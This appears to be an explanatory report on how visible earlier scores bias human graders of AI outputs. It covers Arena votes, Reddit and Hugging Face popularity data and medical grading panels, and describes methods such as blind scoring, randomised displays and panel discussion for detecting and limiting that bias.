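### What Arena voters see before they vote

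Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, says the models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can also compare models they pick by name, but those votes don't affect the public ranking.

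The site chooses the models, but visitors choose whether to vote. They also write their own prompts, so there are normally no earlier votes on the same two answers for them to see. The ranking is public, but voters can't easily use it without knowing which models wrote the answers.

The closest similarity to the music market is in how often each model appears. Under the policy that Arena published in April 2026, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but the site may show new or leading models more often. A leading model can therefore get more votes because it is ahead. However, the number of votes doesn't determine its rank. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength, s, and gives the chance that model A beats model B as

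s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If model A has a strength of 3 and model B has a strength of 2, A should win 60% of the votes between them. More votes make the estimate of A's strength more precise, but they don't raise it. Arena also adjusts for some models appearing more often than others, and it collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model.

A lucky start can still matter if a developer uses it to choose what to release. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model under code names. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each expected to win half of its 1,000 votes, the top scorer will typically win about 52.4% by chance. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has received enough votes after its release. Those new votes should remove most of the luck.

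Voters may sometimes work out which model they are grading. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 unreleased models by asking them questions such as "Who are you?" Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, but this wouldn't exclude votes from people who recognise a model's style. Regular voters get practice at recognising styles because they learn the models' names after every vote.

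People's standards can change even when they see no earlier scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. In fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote.

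Chen and colleagues think better models had raised people's expectations. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so the change affected whether people found an answer acceptable but not which answer they preferred. So if a company's graders become harsher over several months, the company can't assume they are following each other's low scores.

### Reddit votes as training data

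Voting on Reddit comments meets all four conditions. Readers choose which comments to vote on, they can see the scores, votes affect which comments are easiest to find, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. People write most of these comments, so the votes aren't grades of AI outputs, but developers use the votes to train models that grade those outputs.

The 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* treated the Reddit comment with more upvotes as the better of two. It scored answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by a rounded logarithm of their upvotes, plus one point if the asker had accepted the answer. On that scale, answers with 3 and 4 upvotes get the same score, as do answers with 100 and 110. Rounding makes a single early vote matter less, but it doesn't correct large leads that grew from early luck.

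The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, also takes account of when people posted their comments. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Stanford's researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. An earlier comment may be ahead just because more people have had a chance to see it, whereas a later comment has to overcome that disadvantage. (One line in the dataset's documentation states the rule the other way round, but the rest of the documentation is consistent with this version.)

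An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule can help. Suppose the later comment is better in a third of pairs, equally good in a third and worse in a third. It ends up ahead in 50% of the pairs where it is better, 20% where the two are equally good and 5% where it is worse. Labelling every pair by its raw scores would mark the worse comment as better in 18% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs in which the later comment is ahead reduces this to 7% of the pairs kept. But another 27% of the kept pairs contain two equally good comments, so their labels reflect only luck.

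The rule corrects for the earlier comment's head start, but not for what happens once both are posted. If the later comment happens to get a few early votes, it may move up the page and attract more, as posts did in the Reddit voting experiments. The rule will then count it as better. The two comments may also have appeared only seconds apart, leaving the later one with hardly any disadvantage. The dataset includes comments with scores as low as 2, so a single vote can decide a pair.

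The Stanford researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They cite the news-site experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and warn that independent voters might have reached different results. They add that models trained on the dataset may not work well where people vote without seeing the score.

A large lead in votes may not be a more reliable sign of quality than a small one. The dataset's documentation suggests training on pairs in which one comment's score is at least twice the other's, and reports that this improved predictions on many of the remaining pairs. But the labels for those pairs also come from Reddit votes, so a model could do well by learning what becomes popular on Reddit. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models on pairs of Stack Exchange answers, evaluated them on separate tests of AI preferences, and found that the size of the gap in votes made no difference to performance. We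 would expect this if large leads mostly reflect attention, though the tests may also have been too coarse to show a benefit.

*VPO* (2024) relies on the counts more heavily, using the two comments' scores to calculate how strongly a model should prefer one over the other. This makes sense if each vote is an independent opinion, but if later voters followed earlier ones, a score of 200 against 100 is weaker evidence than it seems.

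Researchers still use these votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four subjects from the Stanford dataset, then scores the results with a model that Stanford's researchers had trained partly on the same dataset. If that scoring model learned to give high scores to whatever tends to win on Reddit, it will also give high scores to models that learned to produce it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes upvotes on Reddit stories and jokes, as well as expert decisions such as best-paper awards, which don't depend on a public running tally.

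### Likes and downloads on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, most resembles the music market. Its users choose from nearly three million models, each listed with popularity figures. They can sort the list by likes or downloads, which makes popular models easier to find. Users choose whole models rather than grading individual answers, so a like is closer to a song download than to a grader's score.

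Popularity on the site is extremely unequal. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on all public models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least 180 days old and above a minimum size, 93% had fewer than two likes. This doesn't show that early luck mattered, because many of those models may have been of little use to anyone else.

Wu and colleagues then compared the most popular tenth of the remaining models with the least popular four-fifths. Popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers. Given one model from each group, a program could use features like these to pick the more downloaded one 86% of the time and the more liked one 85% of the time. Success is therefore far from random, although leaving out the models in between made the task easier. But the data come from a single date, and developers may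 improve a model's description after it becomes popular. The comparison also can't show how the same model would have done with a different start.

Likes and downloads also preserve early leads differently. Likes accumulate, so a model keeps the ones it got in its first week. The download figure Wu and colleagues used covers only the last 30 days, so a model soon loses an early lead unless people keep downloading it.

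Many downloads don't reflect a new choice by anyone. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, according to its *Models Download Stats*, and notes elsewhere that its figures can include repeated downloads by the same user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that outdated software keeps loading some models without meaningfully using them. A developer who once chose a model can therefore add to its count every time a program runs. These repeated downloads could extend an early lead even if nobody looked at the counts, a process that didn't exist in the music market.

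The site also has a "trending" order, but how it works is unclear. In a forum thread, *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether it depends on recent downloads, likes or something else, and another replied that the formula probably isn't public. If the formula gives more weight to recent activity, new models could overtake old ones more easily, but a burst of early attention could also bring a model much more attention later.

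*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that a model's total downloads rose steeply after release and then levelled off, possibly because people moved on to newer models. In the music market, no newer songs could draw listeners away, because the list of songs never changed.

No experiment seems to have given extra likes to randomly chosen models and measured the effect. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) examined the claim that "the rich get richer" on the site by measuring how often the most popular models change and whether popular models have more descendants, meaning new models built from them. Neither measure can separate luck from quality, because the best models would stay at the top and have the most descendants even if users ignored popularity and correctly judged quality for themselves.

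## How can a grading programme detect and limit the pull of early scores?

Grading programmes often check grading quality by measuring how often graders agree. That check stops working when graders can see each other's scores, because copying also produces agreement. To find out how strongly graders follow visible scores, a programme has to vary what they see.

### Why high agreement proves little

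A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. In an invented example, two graders pass or fail the same 100 answers, half of them good and half bad. In the first case, neither grader sees the other's labels, and each is right 80% of the time. In the second case, the second grader sees the first one's labels, copies half of them and hurries through the rest, getting only 70% of those right.

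| | Both blind | Second grader sees first label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 13 |
| Second grader's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement | 68% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Each grader passes half of the answers, so chance agreement is 50% in both columns. Kappa rises although the second grader has become less accurate. Of the labels the graders agree on, 16% are now wrong instead of 6%. Eickhoff observed the same rise in agreement and fall in accuracy among crowd workers who could see earlier votes.

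Inflated agreement can also change which system wins a comparison. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) asked trained students to correct the output of two parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of sentences. Both parsers scored about 82% against annotations that people had written from scratch and other people had reviewed. But each parser outscored the other when the reference was a corrected version of its own output. Against corrected versions of the first parser's output, the first parser scored 89% and the second 85%. Against corrected versions of the second parser's output, the first scored 84% and the second 88%.

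Where the versions differed, another student compared them without knowing their origin and preferred the human-based one 57% to 64% of the time. Reviewers had seen an earlier annotation in all three versions, so the difference came from the quality of those annotations, which reviewers did not fully correct.

A grading programme can't rely on graders' confidence any more than on their agreement. Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators were more confident in their work when they saw a model's suggestions, but did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

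Higher agreement among graders who see early scores doesn't prove that the scores did harm. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels agreed more and were also more accurate. To tell whether visible scores helped or harmed accuracy, a programme needs some answers whose correct label it knows, or some blind scores, given by graders who can't see earlier ones.

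Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If two graders each pass 95% of answers and agree on 94%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.37. For this reason, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also reports an adjusted kappa, which in this example would be 0.88 because it sets chance agreement at 50%. But a grading programme can't tell from either version whether one grader copied the other.

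### Testing graders with altered scores

The most direct test is to change the displayed score at random and see whether the next grader's score changes with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, it could work like this:

1. Choose answers whose real first score is 2, 3 or 4, and keep them out of the published results.
2. Each time a grader opens one of these answers, randomly display the first score as one point higher or one point lower than it was.
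3. Let the grader score the answer as usual.
4. Subtract the average score given after a lowered display from the average given after a raised one, and divide by two, because the displayed scores differ by two points.

The result is an estimate of w, the pull in the averaging model. If graders' scores average 3.7 after they see a raised score and 3.3 after they see a lowered one, the pull is 0.2.

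A difference of 0.4 is large enough to detect with a modest number of scores. If scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1, the number needed in each arm of the test is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference² = 2 × 7.84 × 1 / 0.16 = 98

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About 100 scores per arm are therefore enough to detect a pull of 0.2, but they estimate it only to within about 0.14. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 770 scores per arm.

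Every grader should see both raised and lowered scores, so that a harsh grader affects both averages equally. The programme can then also look for graders who follow the displayed scores much more than the rest, as one translator did in the experiment by Riley and colleagues. With a third arm that displays no score, the programme could also measure whether high and low scores pull equally hard, which it can't learn by comparing only the raised and lowered arms.

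The drawback is that the programme shows its graders false information. Graders who find out may stop trusting the display, which would also spoil later tests. The programme can avoid this by using answers that have already received two blind scores two points apart, such as a 2 and a 4, and displaying one of the two scores at random. The calculation is the same as with false scores. But graders disagree about these answers, so the displayed score may pull later scores more strongly than usual.

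A programme that asks for a blind score before showing others can estimate the pull without altering anything. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − blind score) / (advice − blind score)

A grader who first gives a 2, sees an average of 4 and changes the score to 3 has moved halfway towards the average, giving that advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The AI's estimates influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and this influence was stronger under time pressure. The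 experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right.

This measure can exaggerate the pull. If the blind 2 was a mistake and the average of 4 is about right, the grader would have raised the score anyway after a second look at the answer. So some graders should reconsider their scores without seeing anyone else's, as the control group did in the experiment with invented scores from medical reviewers.

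### Running parallel worlds with graders

A strong pull on individuals doesn't necessarily change a programme's results. To test the results themselves, a programme can copy the design of the music market:

1. Divide the graders at random into eight groups, and have three members of each group score every answer in a common set.
2. Have four of the groups work blind. In the other four, show each grader the average of the earlier scores from their own group.
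3. For each answer, calculate how much the final averages differ between the blind groups, and how much they differ between the other groups.
4. Compare the two. The blind groups will differ somewhat because they have different members, so only a larger difference among the other groups is evidence that early scores mattered.

This test needs far more scores than the first. In the averaging model, a pull of 0.5 increases the standard deviation between groups of three by about 18%, and a pull of 0.2 increases it by less than 3%. Detecting the larger increase with 80% power would take about 100 answers, and detecting the smaller one would take about 4,000, or nearly 100,000 scores. The test with altered displays needs only 200 scores.

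Running separate groups of graders is most worth the expense when early scores also affect which answers people grade, because changing the scores shown on assigned items can't detect that effect. It may also be worthwhile before an important decision, since it shows whether all the groups would choose the same model.

Each group must see only its own scores. If an AI judge shows the same score to every group, the groups' scores will move closer together, and the smaller spread will look like an improvement. In that case, the programme should compare the average of the groups that saw the AI's score with the average of the blind groups.

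*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) compares annotators who saw suggested labels with annotators who didn't. Pairs with one annotator from each group agreed about as often as pairs who had both worked without suggestions. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed few labels, although the annotators who saw them had some tendency to prefer the suggested ones.

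### What old scores can reveal

Many programmes already have thousands of recorded scores, but it is hard to tell from them how much early scores influenced later ones. Second scores resemble first scores even when graders work blind, because both reflect the quality of the answer. If answers vary in quality as much as graders vary in their opinions of a single answer, blind scores have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who mistook this for influence would report a pull of 0.5 when the true value was 0. Adjusting for quality helps only as far as the programme can measure quality independently.

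Sequence effects are another source of confusion. These occur when a grader's score for one answer affects the score the same grader gives the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for them by predicting each score from the worker's previous score and a measure of the item's true quality:

score = a + b × previous score + c × true quality + error

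If workers judge each item on its own, b should be zero. Among people rating Spanish-to-English translations, b was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those who had failed quality checks. In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, all but the least careful workers showed the opposite effect and tended to switch labels from one item to the next.

The effect is small, but it can survive averaging. Translations that came after a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that came after a bad one. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. Someone reading the records could easily conclude that the workers had followed each other's scores, which none of them had seen. Giving each grader a separate random order turns this shared error into noise that averages out, and it takes almost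 no extra effort.

Old records are more useful if the programme assigned first graders at random, because a first grader's leniency is then unrelated to the quality of the answer. If answers with lenient first graders also get higher second scores, the second graders were probably following the first scores. The programme can measure leniency from other answers that the same first graders scored blind. But leniency usually varies much less than the two points between altered displays, so a pull is harder to detect. If leniency has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a pull of 0.2 takes about 2,200 answers.

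Time stamps can help too, because they identify graders who opened an answer before anyone had scored it and so were effectively blind. Comparing their scores with later ones is fair only if the early graders are similar to the later ones and the answers they scored first were no easier.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to hide all scores until a grader has submitted their own. This prevents the scores from influencing anyone's grading, but grading can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, annotators needed about 50% more time to label texts from scratch than to check a model's labels. But visible labels don't always save time. Schroeder and colleagues found that workers were no faster with them.

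Hiding scores also prevents graders from catching each other's mistakes. A programme can still allow this by asking each grader for a blind score, storing it, and only then showing the other graders' scores. This adds one step per answer and some time for reconsidering. The programme can use the blind scores to measure agreement and the revised scores for the result. Publishing both would let readers see how much the graders changed their scores.

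Graders should give the blind score after a full reading. Eickhoff's workers became less accurate when they had to judge a document before seeing its text, but not when they read the text first and saw the irrelevant details later. Reading first may therefore give some protection against later distractions, though the experiment did not test whether it protects against other people's scores. Rosbach's pathologists still moved a long way towards the AI's estimate after making a blind one, so storing the blind score preserves an independent opinion, but the revised score may not be independent.

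Some programmes can't hide early scores, for instance because their software always shows reviewers the first label. They can at least vary who scores first, which requires little more than a scheduling rule. This doesn't help if the first score always comes from the same AI judge.

For pass-or-fail labels, blind grading needs fewer labels if two graders label each answer and only their disagreements go to a third, who also works blind. In the example with two graders who are each right 80% of the time, they disagree on 32 of the 100 answers. If the third grader is right on 80% of those, the final labels are right 89.6% of the time. This takes 232 labels. Having three blind graders label every answer would take 300 and be no more accurate, because a third label can't change the majority when the first two agree.

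The saving depends on the first two graders not seeing each other's labels. When the second grader sees the first label, only 19 answers reach the third grader, and final accuracy is 83.2%. Most of the remaining errors are wrong labels that the first two graders agreed on, which this procedure never checks.

*Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, an eye-screening study, had a way to catch such errors. Its senior graders received every image on which the first two graders disagreed, plus a random 40% of all images. If senior graders don't know which images are in dispute, the random sample also stops them from assuming that every case is difficult. A large programme could check a much smaller share, since it would only need to estimate how often agreed labels are wrong.

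Extra pay is a less promising remedy, since a bonus made no meaningful difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

A checklist can help a programme notice these problems before grading starts. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, adapts 12 questions from a checklist for business decisions. One asks whether the task gives workers any idea of how other people judged the items, and another asks whether workers might focus too much on a reference point (anchoring). When Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers, they could not rule out the influence of other people's judgements in 15% of them and could not rule out anchoring in 81%. The task designs in those papers left room for these biases, but the biases may not have occurred.

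In their own trial of the checklist, Draws and colleagues found that workers labelling the viewpoints of search results tended to give later labels similar to their first one. They took this as a sign of anchoring, but a worker who reads everything as favourable would produce the same pattern. After they recruited better workers and removed ambiguous items, the correlation disappeared and agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.79. An AI grading programme can't always remove ambiguous answers, because those are often the ones it needs people to grade.

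### When sharing reasons corrects errors

The strongest case for letting graders confer comes from medical images, where one person can point out something that the others missed. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. A majority vote of their first grades had identified only 88% of the cases that the final consensus rated moderate or worse.

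That number depends on the consensus being right, and the same three people produced both sets of grades. But a second look could settle many of the corrections, such as those involving dust on the lens that resembled signs of disease. The discussion also revealed that some specialists had been applying a different rule for swelling near the centre of the retina, counting deposits up to twice as far away as the protocol allowed. More blind grading would not have shown why those grades differed.

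Separate panels give a better test, as they did with the grant reviewers. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two groups of radiologists with no members in common. Three radiologists from each group read each image alone, then exchanged comments online without knowing each other's identities. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement between the two groups and 0 means none:

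| Finding | One reader from each group | Majority of three blind readers | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion clearly helped with fractures and oedema. For the other findings, most or all of the improvement came from combining three blind opinions. For one image, the two panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and settled on opposite answers.

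Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm once someone points them out. Even for fractures, the panels could have skipped the discussion. When Duggan and colleagues counted a fracture as present if any of the three blind readers had reported one, agreement between the groups was 0.75. A programme checking chatbot answers for false statements could similarly collect every error that blind graders report and have someone verify each one.

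Crowd workers can also benefit from exchanging reasons. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had workers label short texts alone, then put those who disagreed into small groups to discuss the texts under pseudonyms. Each person then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Schaekermann and colleagues concluded that discussion can improve accuracy, and that exchanging arguments is an important part of why. But their comparison groups, whose members reconsidered without discussion, had only about 25 people each, so there is limited evidence that exchanging arguments helps much more than just seeing that others disagree.

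Groups were less likely to settle a case when members blamed the disagreement on vague definitions, contradictory evidence or personal taste. They were more likely to settle it when one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because the most active person wore the others down. Schaekermann and colleagues also offered a bonus when everyone in a group chose the expert answer, which gave workers a reason to prefer unanimity.

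The Delphi method tries to preserve the exchange of reasons while reducing this pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and justify their answers. A facilitator summarises the responses, and the experts then reconsider, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. But anonymity doesn't remove the influence of other people's answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial influence in a laboratory version of Delphi, even on purely logical questions. The groups' accuracy depended heavily on whether people tend to answer the question confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided, so a grading form should perhaps allow "unsure" as a first answer.

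### Which procedure to use

Blind grading with a separate random order for each grader is usually best for comparing two models over thousands of answers. The programme can average out individual errors, so it gains little from having graders discuss their scores. If it needs pass-or-fail labels on a limited budget, two blind graders, with a third to settle disagreements, will serve the same purpose at lower cost, provided that someone also checks a random sample of the labels on which the first two agreed.

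Discussion is most useful when a grader can point to evidence, such as a broken step in a proof. Graders should first record a blind score and their reasons, then read the other graders' reasons without names attached and score again. If they still disagree, a separate expert can decide alone. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a senior specialist did this after two others had each graded an image three times.

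When graders disagree about taste, such as whether an answer is too blunt, a consensus may only hide that users will disagree too. The programme should keep the blind scores and report their spread.

Discussion is also a good way to find gaps in a rubric before grading begins. But a panel's private understanding of what deserves a 3 doesn't help other panels, as the grant reviewers showed. The programme should write any new definitions into the rubric, then test it by having people who took no part in the discussion grade blind.

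An early visible score can do the most harm on a small expert panel that judges a single model before release. Blind scoring would take such a panel only a few extra minutes, with three chemists, for example, each writing down a score and their reasons before seeing the others'. If two of them give a 3 and one gives a 0, the company should publish those scores alongside any later consensus, because the disagreement may be the panel's most useful finding.
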